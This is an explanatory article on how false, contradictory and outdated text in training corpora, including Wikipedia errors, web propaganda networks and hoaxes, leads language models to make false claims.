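# Erroneous, conflicting and outdated training data as causes of false claims by language models

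## What does it mean for training data to cause a false claim?

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, its corpus, which consists mostly of web pages, books, encyclopedia articles, forum threads and other text that people wrote for other purposes. Much of that text is accurate, but some is wrong, some contradicts other text in the corpus, and some was correct when written but is now out of date. Any of these flaws can lead a model to state something false with confidence. Models also make false claims that appear nowhere in their training text, and telling the two cases apart takes some knowledge of how training works.

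### How text becomes memory

Developers train a model in stages, and pretraining is the first and longest. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the model one stretch of text after another. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. The model learns facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them individually. For example, putting a high probability on "Riyadh" after "The capital of Saudi Arabia is" improves the model's predictions on many pages, so training stores that association in the weights. What a model can recall from its weights alone, without a document to consult,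 is its parametric memory.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model, or base model, into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, which changes its manner, how often it declines to answer, and which of several possible answers it gives. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that several post-training methods make models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions less often.

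Many assistants can also search the web. In this process, called retrieval, the search software adds the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. The assistant may therefore repeat an error from a page that was never in its training corpus. This error can look identical to a learned one, but the two need different repairs. A retrieved error disappears once the search stops returning the bad page, while a learned error stays in the weights until further training changes them. Retrieval also doesn't stop a model from drawing on what it learned in training. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test in which models received documents that contradicted common knowledge and often answered from common knowledge anyway.

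Researchers isolate parametric memory by testing models without search tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models tested in 2025 on *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, with 55.6 out of 100. The score combines accuracy on all the questions with accuracy on those the model attempted. More recent models recall more, but far from everything. The highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall across economically relevant fields, is 68%, by Claude Fable 5.1.

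### Three flaws in the text

The plainest flaw is a false statement. Plenty of people have written that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, and it does not.

Contradictions are harder to notice, because each text may seem fine on its own. Some pages credit Sigmund Freud with the line "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", and others point out that there is no solid evidence he ever said or wrote it. A large corpus contains both claims, and the model is pretrained on both with nothing to mark which is right.

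Some false claims come from statements that were true when written. An article from 2022 that calls the Tokyo Games the most recent Summer Olympics was correct until the Paris Games of 2024. With its date attached, the article is still an accurate record of 2022, so deleting it from the corpus would be an odd remedy. A model makes a false claim when it gives the old answer as current, which can easily happen if the answer changed after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end.

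### Likely text and true text

Pretraining passes on errors, conflicts and outdated information in the data because its objective doesn't measure truth. It minimises a loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is calculated the same way whether that token completes a superstition or a law of physics.

Suppose that 100 passages in a corpus begin "If you smash a mirror", and that 70 of them continue with seven years of bad luck and 30 with broken glass. If a model gives the superstition probability *p* and broken glass the rest, its average loss on these passages is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*). This is lowest at *p* = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. A model that gave the superstition a probability of only 0.1 would be much more accurate about mirrors, but its loss would be about 1.64, so training would push it back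 towards 0.7. If the software that runs the trained model always picks the most probable continuation, the output will be the superstition every time, rather than 70% of the time.

On most subjects, most writers describe the world more or less correctly, so the most likely continuation is also the true one. The prediction also depends on the surrounding text, so a model predicts different continuations for a page of folklore and a page of physics. But when a mistake is common in all sorts of text, the training objective does not discourage the model from repeating it. False text is also only one cause of false answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that real corpora contain errors and half-truths, but they prove that this kind of training would produce some errors even from a corpus that had none.

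### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, used the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that the training objective encourages because the answer is likely under the training text. They contrasted it with a failure to learn. For example, GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643), and that error is presumably not common on the web. They predicted that larger models, which fit their training text more closely, would make fewer multiplication errors but produce more imitative falsehoods.

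Lin and colleagues' benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. They wrote every question to tempt a model into repeating something that some people wrongly believe. GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis, and that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions. A human participant with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of 250. The 58% is not an estimate of how often the model is truthful in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that were hard for models. For 437 of them, they first tried out candidates on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right.

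The prediction about size held for the models of the time. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one about sixty times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because it counted empty answers, even "No comment", as truthful, and small models gave many of them. It cannot explain all of it, because the larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model has to favour one of the given answers.

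Lin and colleagues tested whether the models were imitating their training text or were confused by the odd phrasing of the questions. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia of the same form, and the larger models did better on these controls. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. The GPT-Neo/J models also got worse on the original questions with size, although nobody had picked the questions with them in mind. These results are decent evidence for imitation, but they are indirect because the checks measure only how models answer, not how often the false claims occur in the training text.

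Later models do far better on TruthfulQA. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025) judged that the strongest model it tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to the human level, and that scores now seemed to rise with size even among base models. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared 63 base models from 16 families and found that in most families truthfulness scores fall as small models grow, then rise above a threshold that varies from about 0.1 billion to 7 billion weights. Two families trained on carefully selected text, Phi and Qwen3, show no fall. That is what one would expect if imitating bad text caused the fall, though Amin could not fully separate the effect of data selection from other changes in training.

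The scores should be interpreted with some care. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that uses only surface features of the answers, mainly the number of negations, and not the questions. On the current two-choice version, it picks the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Is a repeated falsehood a hallucination?

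People usually call a confident false statement by a model a hallucination. Researchers disagree about whether the word covers the knuckle answer.

Bang and colleagues define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or input, so they do not count a false claim that any part of the training data supports. One of their examples is a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris Games have taken place. They treat this as a problem of "factuality" because the answer agrees with the training data. In contrast, a model hallucinates if it is asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and describes its unusual collection of novels. They conclude that TruthfulQA does not measure hallucination, because much of what it detects is models repeating human errors that they learned.

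*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) counts as a hallucination any claim in a model's output that does not match established world knowledge or the context the user supplied. By that definition, the Tokyo answer and the knuckle answer are both hallucinations. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) uses a similarly broad definition, covering fluent text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence.

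The choice of definition affects what a hallucination rate measures. Under the narrow definition, a model could have a hallucination rate of zero and still give many false answers because of faults in its corpus. The broad definition produces a single rate that mixes faults of the corpus with faults of the model. Bang and colleagues defend the narrow definition partly because the two kinds of fault need different remedies. Training a model to decline when it is unsure will reduce invention, for instance, but it won't provide the newer information needed to correct an outdated answer. They also argue that a standard of truth outside the model can be hard to define and sometimes controversial, whereas the training data supply a standard internal to it.

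Both standards are hard to apply. Few outsiders can inspect the whole training corpus of a commercial model, so Bang and colleagues have to assume that it includes Wikipedia and test models against that. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that established knowledge has no single definition for some facts, so they choose one reference source for each task. Reference answers can also become outdated. According to TruthfulQA's answer key, recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country. This was wrong for a while because Thailand decriminalised the drug after the benchmark came out, then later reversed course.

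### Data errors and model errors

The dispute over the word matters less once false answers are sorted by their relation to the training text. Ravichander and colleagues sort them into three types, which reduce to two terms.

A **data error** is a false answer that repeats something from the training data that is wrong, outdated or taken out of context. For example, the Three Laws of Robotics are fine in a novel but false as a description of real machines. A **model error** is a false answer that the training data do not support or that they contradict. This includes invention, as with the bookshop, and cases where the model gets a fact wrong even though the training data contained the correct one.

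Ravichander and colleagues searched pretraining corpora for the source of particular mistakes. They found that some mistakes appeared in the training text, while models made others even though the text contained the correct information. Models that write code sometimes import software packages that do not exist, and the names of those packages often appear in the training text exactly as the model gives them. But when models gave the wrong universities for US senators, the right information was often in the training text. The proportion of each kind varies considerably from task to task.

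The boundary between data errors and model errors is less clear when the training text contradicts itself. If a corpus holds both a true and a false version of a fact and the model gives the false one, that is a data error, although a better model might have favoured the true version. If half the sources give a person's birth year as 1950 and half as 1952, and the model answers 1951, that is a model error because no text supports 1951, even though the conflict in the data may well have provoked it. Bang and colleagues accept that contradictory data can lead to output that matches no particular part of the corpus, and they call such output a hallucination.

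Finding a false claim in the training data also doesn't show that the data caused the model to make it. A model might have made up the same plausible package name even if the name had never appeared in training. Strictly, training text caused a false claim only if the model would have answered differently without that text, and the direct test is to retrain the model with the text removed or changed. This is prohibitively expensive for a large model, so the evidence on commercial systems consists mostly of matches between their false claims and text in the training data. Clearer causal evidence comes from smaller models and from experiments that plant false text on purpose.

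## How much misinformation is in the text models are trained on?

A training corpus can contain trillions of tokens, so developers assemble it with software and nobody checks the individual statements. The amount of false text in it depends on its sources and on what the software filters out.

### From web pages to a corpus

Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. One month's crawl holds 2.2 billion pages from 34.2 million domains, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Mozilla (2024) examined 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64% were trained on Common Crawl's data. More than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens came from Common Crawl. The nonprofit deliberately keeps offensive and unreliable pages because it wants the archive to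 serve many purposes, including research on hate speech, and it leaves filtering to whoever uses the data.

Developers therefore filter the crawl before training on it. In an early and well-documented example, Google researchers made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the April 2019 crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the filtering rules. The software deleted lines that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark. It discarded pages that had fewer than five sentences, "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, or any word from a list of obscenities, and pages that a language detector gave less than a 0.99 probability of being English. Of the crawl's 1.4 trillion tokens of English text, 156 billion remained, about 11%.

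Newer corpora are built the same way with better tools. FineWeb2 covers more than a thousand languages, and *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) lists the main steps in building it: identifying each page's language, applying quality filters, and removing duplicates. The quality filters include simple rules on features such as a page's length and its proportion of ordinary words. The deduplication software compares short fingerprints of the documents and keeps one copy from each group that nearly match.

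Finally, developers mix the filtered web text with other sources. *RedPajama* (2024), an attempt to recreate the corpus of Meta's first LLaMA model from 2023, lists its seven sources as Common Crawl, C4, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, computer code and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The extra sources fill gaps in the web text. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) used classifiers on more than 90 crawls and found that homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of the documents, while finance, law and science were among the rarest subjects. It recommends adding company filings, court records and academic papers to make models capable in those fields. Adding such sources also increases the share of text that somebody checked before publishing it, although even Wikipedia and scientific papers contain errors. The effect was limited in LLaMA's case because Common Crawl and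 C4 together still supplied 82% of the data.

### What the filters miss

None of these steps checks whether a statement is true. A well-written English article claiming that a vaccine causes infertility would pass every C4 rule listed above if it had more than five sentences, all ending in full stops, and no obscenities. The word list could also remove an accurate page about sexual health because of a single word. Dodge and colleagues found that the list disproportionately removed text from and about minorities, including pages that discuss LGBTQ+ people.

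Other filters keep pages that resemble a set of text the developers consider good. Mozilla reports that some developers chose this set by upvotes on Reddit, a discussion site, which measure what its users liked. CCNet, the software that sorted Common Crawl pages for LLaMA, scores a page by how well a small statistical model trained on Wikipedia predicts its text. A false article written in the style of an encyclopedia would score well.

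These filters probably remove some false text by accident. Spam, machine-made filler and scam pages are often badly written as well as untrue, and careful publishers tend to write in complete sentences. The filters are much less effective against well-written misinformation.

Deduplication is the step that most directly affects repeated falsehoods. If a thousand sites paste the same false story, the software may keep only one copy, so the claim appears far less often in the training data. But the software recognises copies by their wording, so if a thousand people describe the same myth in their own words, all their versions will stay in the corpus. FineWeb2 removes duplicates within each language separately, so a story translated into forty languages would stay in the corpus in all forty.

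### Which sites are in the corpus

Nobody can fact-check a corpus sentence by sentence, so researchers usually look at which websites its text came from. In 2023, The Washington Post published the best-known analysis of this kind with the Allen Institute for AI, ranking the websites in the C4 corpus. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, came 65th, and Breitbart, a right-wing American news site, came 159th. Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, was 27,505th, and 4chan, a message board with many conspiracy theories, was 484,297th.

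The high ranks of RT and Breitbart are less striking given how little of the text each site supplied. Sites are ranked by number of tokens, and according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds*, the largest, Google Patents, supplied 0.46% of them. Wikipedia came second with 0.19%, and The New York Times fourth with 0.06%. RT ranked 65th, so its share was below 0.06%. In Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*, the Post's journalists explained that the top 1,000 sites held only 8% of the tokens. The other 92% was spread over more than 15 million domains. About a third of all the domains could not be sorted by subject, often because the site no longer existed.

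Most of those small sites have no credibility rating either. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) matched one month of Common Crawl, with 132.5 million domains (subdomains counted separately), against a database that combines expert ratings from six sources. The database covers about 11,500 domains, fewer than one for every 10,000 in the crawl. They also trained a model to predict a site's rating from its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.137 on average, compared with 0.167 for guessing the average rating every time. A model that used only the links between sites did slightly better, at 0.129. Software can therefore extend the experts' ratings to unrated sites, but not with much precision.

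Filtered corpora can be studied in the same way. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides domain statistics for 96 crawls and the page addresses in C4 and two later corpora, RefinedWeb and CulturaX. Researchers can use these to see which sites each set of filters kept. Estimating the amount of misinformation would still require ratings for millions of unrated sites.

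### The Pravda network

Some publishers may be putting false text on the web partly so that language models will learn from it. The most closely watched case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that only republish posts from Russian state media, Telegram channels and official sites. CheckFirst, a research company that sells access to its archive of the network, had collected about 15 million articles from 88 sites in 47 languages by October 2026. The network was then adding around 18,000 articles a day, according to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026).

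The Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, reported in *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) that Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Part of the reason is that the network's English site publishes a full directory of its pages, which makes them easy for a crawler to find. By contrast, many sites in Glassbridge, a pro-China network, load their articles with scripts that Common Crawl's software does not run, so the archive holds empty pages for them.

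Forty thousand pages is a small part of the archive. A single monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, so even if one crawl held all forty thousand, they would be 20 in every million. DFRLab's researchers expect them to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. This is more plausible for minor incidents that few other outlets covered, because the network's pages could make up much of the training text about them. On a widely reported event, they would compete with thousands of other pages.

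DFRLab could not test the prediction directly, because the training data of the large model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. DFRLab instead tested the model on older propaganda, by giving it the opening sentence of an article and seeing whether it could complete the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article from January 2023 that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model did not reproduce any of the articles the researchers tried from a site in another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from the site.

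DFRLab concluded that a page's presence in Common Crawl does not guarantee that a model trains on it. This is probably right, since Meta filters and deduplicates its data, but the failed test is weak evidence for it. A model rarely memorises a page word for word after training on it once, so the Doppelgänger pages may have been in the training data even though the test did not detect them. In the successful test, the model completed an article from its first sentence, which shows that the text, or a copy of it, was in the training data. However, the model might still answer a plain question about the laboratories correctly.

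*The Digital Poisoners*, by Nicolo Brandizzi, reports a more alarming result for filtered data. Brandizzi searched Common Crawl and Nemotron, a filtered corpus from NVIDIA, for 306 domains that he associated with the Pravda network. He found 2 matching documents per million in Nemotron's low-quality portion and 30 per million in its high-quality portion. He took this as a sign that quality filters struggle with subtle propaganda.

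A more ordinary explanation is probably that many of Brandizzi's matches in Common Crawl come from other sites. The matches include 3,783 documents from 2013 and about 880,000 from 2020, whereas CheckFirst's collection of the network's articles begins in June 2023. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages and is a common name for newspapers, including mainstream ones in Ukraine and Slovakia. Ukrainian and Slovak made up 68% of the matches he analysed by language. If most of the matches come from ordinary newspapers, a good filter should put them in the high-quality portion. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the matching documents as hardcore propaganda.

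Earlier investigations by DFRLab and others found that Pravda content had reached chatbots' answers through retrieval. CheckFirst notes that some researchers attribute such citations to a shortage of credible pages on niche topics rather than to deliberate manipulation. Under either explanation, the citations don't show how much of the network's text any model was trained on, or how many false documents it takes to change an answer.

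### Who turns the crawlers away

The mix of text available for training is changing because many news publishers now ask AI companies' crawlers to stay out. They do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists crawlers by name and the pages each should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, but major crawlers generally follow the file.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. They took the labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades news outlets for accuracy, and checked each site's robots.txt file for rules on 63 AI crawlers. They used old copies of the files in the Internet Archive to track changes over time. The percentages below are the shares of sites that told a crawler to avoid every page. CCBot is Common Crawl's crawler.

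| Type of site and crawler | September 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable, at least one AI crawler | 23% | nearly 60% |
| Misinformation, at least one AI crawler | 4.6% | 9.2% |
| Reputable, CCBot | 4.8% | 48.2% |
| Misinformation, CCBot | 1.0% | 3.1% |

Popularity might explain part of the gap, because the reputable sites in the sample tend to be more popular and popular sites can afford staff to manage these files. The researchers concluded that it cannot explain all of it, because 10 of the 14 misinformation sites they could check among the world's 10,000 most popular sites set no limits on AI crawlers.

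The gap in actual access may be narrower than the table suggests. Some sites refuse a crawler's requests whatever the rules in their robots.txt file. When the researchers sent requests under the name of ClaudeBot, the crawler of the AI company Anthropic, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused them. Under another Anthropic crawler name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%.

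Suppose, as a made-up example, that 90% of the news text in a crawl comes from reputable sites and 10% from misinformation sites. If blocking then stops CCBot from collecting 48% of the reputable sites' text and 3% of the misinformation sites' text, the share from misinformation sites rises from 10% to about 17%. The real change could be smaller or larger, since the sites that block may publish more or less than the others. The calculation also covers only new text, and developers can still use older crawls, which contain years of articles from sites that now block.

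Publishers are trying to close that gap as well. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that Digital Content Next, a trade body for major American publishers, had sent Common Crawl a legal letter demanding that the nonprofit stop collecting its members' protected articles and remove those already in its datasets. Common Crawl keeps a public list of publishers that have opted out, including the BBC, Reuters and The Washington Post, but Digital Content Next questioned in the letter whether Common Crawl follows the publishers' instructions. If Common Crawl deleted the old articles, the share of text from reputable sources would fall in past crawls as well as new ones.

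Licensing can restore some of the text lost when publishers block crawlers. Many of these publishers are willing to sell their articles, and a company that buys a licence can train on them if the contract allows it, even if the site's robots.txt file blocks its crawler. News Corp is on Common Crawl's opt-out list and has had a deal with OpenAI since 2024. But a deal helps only the company that pays, not developers of open models, who depend more on public crawls. A contract may also cover only the display of articles in search-based answers, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Since companies rarely disclose what they train on, outsiders cannot tell how much of the lost text licensing replaces.

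An earlier count by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found a similar divide. *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites* (Brewster, Fishman and Glick, 2024) covered the 500 news sites with the most engagement. Of the 414 with high ratings, 67% asked at least one of seven AI crawlers to stay out, compared with two of the 23 with low ratings (9%). The analysis cannot support the headline's further claim that chatbots are relying on low-quality sources instead, because it covered robots.txt files and no training data. Even according to the article, nobody can say precisely how often chatbots rely on such sources. NewsGuard also sells its ratings to AI companies, so it benefits if they worry about the quality of their sources, which is another reason to be careful with the headline. The count itself agrees with the larger study, which used another organisation's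 ratings.

### From bad sites to false claims

All these measurements concern whole sites, and a site's rating is a poor guide to the accuracy of any one sentence on it. RT publishes football results and weather reports. The Pravda network copies some accurate news along with the propaganda. Highly rated newspapers print mistakes and quote false statements by politicians.

Text from honest publishers can also contain errors or be out of date. Google Patents, the largest single source in C4, uses machine translation for patents written in other languages, and Dodge and colleagues estimate that this could affect more than a tenth of the patents in the corpus. Software also extracted the text of many older patents from scanned paper, which introduced spelling errors and left out words. Dodge and colleagues estimate that about 92% of the pages in a sample from C4 dated from 2011 to 2019, with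 a long tail of older pages. A page from 2005 can be out of date even if its source is excellent.

Nobody seems to have measured the share of false claims in a full pretraining corpus. Researchers would have to split a large sample of text into claims and check each one against a trusted source. Many sentences, such as opinions, jokes and lines of fiction, would not be clearly true or false.

The closest estimate comes from *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a paper about training models on text that another model has written. As a comparison for the accuracy of the generated text, the researchers had a language model judge a random sample of 10,000 real pretraining documents. It found a factual error in 1.81% of them and no error in 66.74%, and it classed the factuality of the remaining 31.44% as undefined. If the judge is right, about 2.6% of the documents that can be true or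 false contain an error.

With 10,000 documents, the sampling error is only about a quarter of a percentage point either way. The language model used as the judge is a much bigger source of uncertainty. It will probably not mark a common misconception as an error if it learned the same misconception from its own training data, and it may not notice a wrong date in the history of a small town. Such missed errors would make the 1.81% estimate too low. The estimate is also a share of documents, so a long article with one wrong date counts as much as a page that is entirely made up. At this rate, a corpus with as many documents as C4 (365 million) would contain about 6.6 million documents with errors.

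The same judge found errors in 15.09% of the documents written by a model trained on the smaller of two datasets, and in 8.65% of those written by a model trained on the larger. If the judge is roughly consistent, mixing such text into a corpus adds documents that contain errors several times as often as the original ones.

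## How many errors are in Wikipedia and other trusted sources?

Wikipedia, books and scientific papers probably contain a smaller share of false statements than the open web. But their errors are repeated more during training, because developers often train a model several times on the text they trust.

### Upweighting

Developers decide how often to draw text from each dataset in the corpus during pretraining. Upweighting a dataset means giving it a larger share of the training than its share of the text, so the model trains on that dataset several times while seeing only part of others.

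OpenAI published the full mixture for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Training ran for 300 billion tokens:

| Dataset | Share of training | Passes through the dataset | Size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 (selected web pages) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
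| Wikipedia (English) | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

Common Crawl made up 82% of the text in these datasets but only 60% of the 300 billion training tokens. Training therefore used 180 billion of the 410 billion tokens in the filtered crawl, or 44%. It went through Wikipedia 3.4 times, so a Wikipedia article appeared nearly eight times as often as an average page from the crawl (3.4 / 0.44 ≈ 7.7). A mistake in one article got about as much exposure as the same mistake on eight web pages. OpenAI's researchers expected this repetition to cause a little overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text instead of learning general patterns, and accepted that in return for better data.

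A factor of eight is small compared with the thousands of pages on which a popular myth can appear. It matters more for obscure facts, such as the year a village was founded, because the corpus may contain nothing on the subject except the Wikipedia article and a few pages that copied from it.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes the training mixture for DeepMind's model Gopher. The researchers fixed Wikipedia's share at 2% so that training would cover all of it at least once. They gave books 30% of most of the remaining text, after comparing how well models trained on different mixtures did on language tests. The tests mentioned include predicting the last word of a passage, which is a poor measure of whether the books were accurate. Outsiders cannot calculate such figures for most current assistants, because their mixtures are secret.

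### Facts that contradict other facts

Checking all of Wikipedia against outside sources would take an enormous amount of work, but software can look for places where it contradicts itself. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) uses a system called CLAIRE to do this. CLAIRE starts from an atomic fact, a short statement that can be verified on its own. A language model searches the rest of Wikipedia for relevant passages, looks up ambiguous names and technical terms, and searches again if necessary. It then gives a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that something in Wikipedia contradicts the fact, and a person reviews the evidence.

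The researchers drew 700 facts at random from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them as potentially inconsistent, and manual checks confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). For the whole encyclopedia, that interval implies between 37.6 million and 121.9 million inconsistent facts.

Semnani and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the 656 facts it did not flag. On a separate human-labelled test set, it was right about 69.3% of the facts, missing some contradictions and raising false alarms about other facts. Another sample of 700 facts might also have given a lower figure, so the data support "at least 1.6%" more firmly than "at least 3.3%".

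Neither figure is the share of Wikipedia that is false. One article says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman, received a dukedom in 1515, and a table in another dates the title to 1492, the year of his birth. Both statements count as inconsistent, although the first is correct. Some contradictions involve no mistake, because two articles define a term differently. But CLAIRE cannot detect an error if nothing else in Wikipedia mentions the subject. The share of false facts could be lower than 3.3% or much higher.

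To study the kinds of contradiction, the researchers built a second collection from about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. They deliberately chose facts that were likely to conflict with others, and ended up with 331 confirmed contradictions:

| Type of contradiction | Share of the 331 |
|---|---|
| Numbers that differ by one unit | 23.0% |
| Other numerical differences | 31.7% |
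| Logical contradictions | 17.5% |
| Different definitions | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or order of events | 7.9% |
| Wrong person, organisation or place | 6.0% |
| Different categories | 2.1% |
| Locations | 1.2% |

The two numerical types together make up 54.7%. In a typical off-by-one case, one article dates the oldest deciphered sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC, while another dates the seal that carries it to about 2690 BC, in the 27th. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer contained a larger error, giving his colleague Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29. Costa's own article says he was born in 1902, which would make him 34. The age fits Niemeyer, so an editor probably attached it to the wrong man. A model that learned mistakes like these would give a slightly wrong year or number, and few users would notice.

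The paper also reports rates by subject, from 17.7% for history to 5.6% for mathematics. Its appendix describes these as the distribution of "potentially inconsistent claims", so they are not rates of confirmed contradictions. Even the mathematics figure is higher than the confirmed rate for Wikipedia as a whole. The ranking of subjects is also weak evidence, because only 44 facts in the random sample were flagged, which leaves only a few for each subject.

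These contradictions also affect the tests researchers use to evaluate models. FEVEROUS is a set of claims for testing fact-checking software against Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues estimate that other Wikipedia text contradicts 7.3% of the claims FEVEROUS labels as supported. The figure is 4.0% for AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have a single answer each. A model that answers one of the affected questions from the contradicting text would be marked wrong even if that text is right.

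### Hoaxes

Some false Wikipedia articles are deliberate. Anyone with an account can create an article, and since November 2007 experienced volunteers have checked new ones in a process called patrol. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected 21,218 articles that had gone through patrol and that editors eventually deleted as hoaxes. Editors flagged 90% of them within an hour of patrol, 92% within a day and 96% within a month. About one in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that got through its first day had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

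These figures are reassuring for someone reading Wikipedia, but somewhat less so for someone training a model on it. Developers train on a copy of Wikipedia from a particular day, so a hoax that lasts twenty minutes will almost never be included, while one that lasts five years will be in every copy made during that time. The hoaxes in a training corpus are therefore mostly the ones that editors find hardest to spot. A corpus built from an old copy still contains them after Wikipedia has deleted them.

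Wikipedia editors gave "good article" status, a mark of quality, to an article about the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened. The article kept that status for half a decade before someone exposed it as false in 2012.

Kumar and colleagues also showed people pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. People were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the researchers' classifier was right 86% of the time on the same pairs. People tended to trust well-formatted articles, whereas the classifier also used information from outside the article, such as the creator's editing history and whether other articles had mentioned the subject before.

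The count leaves out undiscovered hoaxes. It also covers only whole articles about invented subjects, because Wikipedia has no way of marking a single false fact in an otherwise accurate article. Such false facts may well be more common than hoax articles, and readers have less reason to suspect them.

### Circular citation

An invented sentence with no source is easy to remove from Wikipedia, since any editor may delete it. It becomes much harder to remove if it acquires a source, which can happen by accident. Somebody adds a false sentence to an article, and a journalist or author repeats it without saying where it came from. Later, an editor looking for a source finds the newspaper or book and cites it in a footnote. The footnote then seems to confirm the article, although the newspaper or book got the claim from the article.

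In July 2008 an American student added "Brazilian aardvark", a nickname he had made up, to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. British newspapers used the name, including the Telegraph in 2010, and the Wikipedia article later cited the Telegraph piece as evidence for it.

Other hoaxes have spread from Wikipedia to outside sources without being cited back. Kumar and colleagues mention "Jar'Edo Wens", a supposed Aboriginal Australian god with his own Wikipedia article. At least one nonfiction book listed him as a real god before the hoax was discovered in March 2015. If an editor had cited that book in the article, the hoax would have appeared to have independent support.

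In a training corpus, circular citation turns one made-up claim into several documents that seem independent. Deduplication will not remove these documents, because each author words the claim differently. They are also likely to be newspapers, books and encyclopedia articles, which developers upweight. CLAIRE would probably miss the false claim, since it detects disagreement and all the sources agree.

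### Machine-written text in reference works

Software was writing Wikipedia articles long before chatbots existed. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review, traces the practice back to a bot that wrote articles from US census results. More than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions are automatically generated, and one user generated over a million articles, of disputed quality, in the Egyptian Arabic edition. Bots like the census one copy from a database, so most of their errors come from it.

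Chatbots also introduce errors. The best evidence comes from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains people, many of them students, to edit Wikipedia. Its programmes account for about 19% of new active editors on the English edition, according to its report *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). Staff ran all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%), all created after ChatGPT's release, and about half the staff spent a month checking them by hand.

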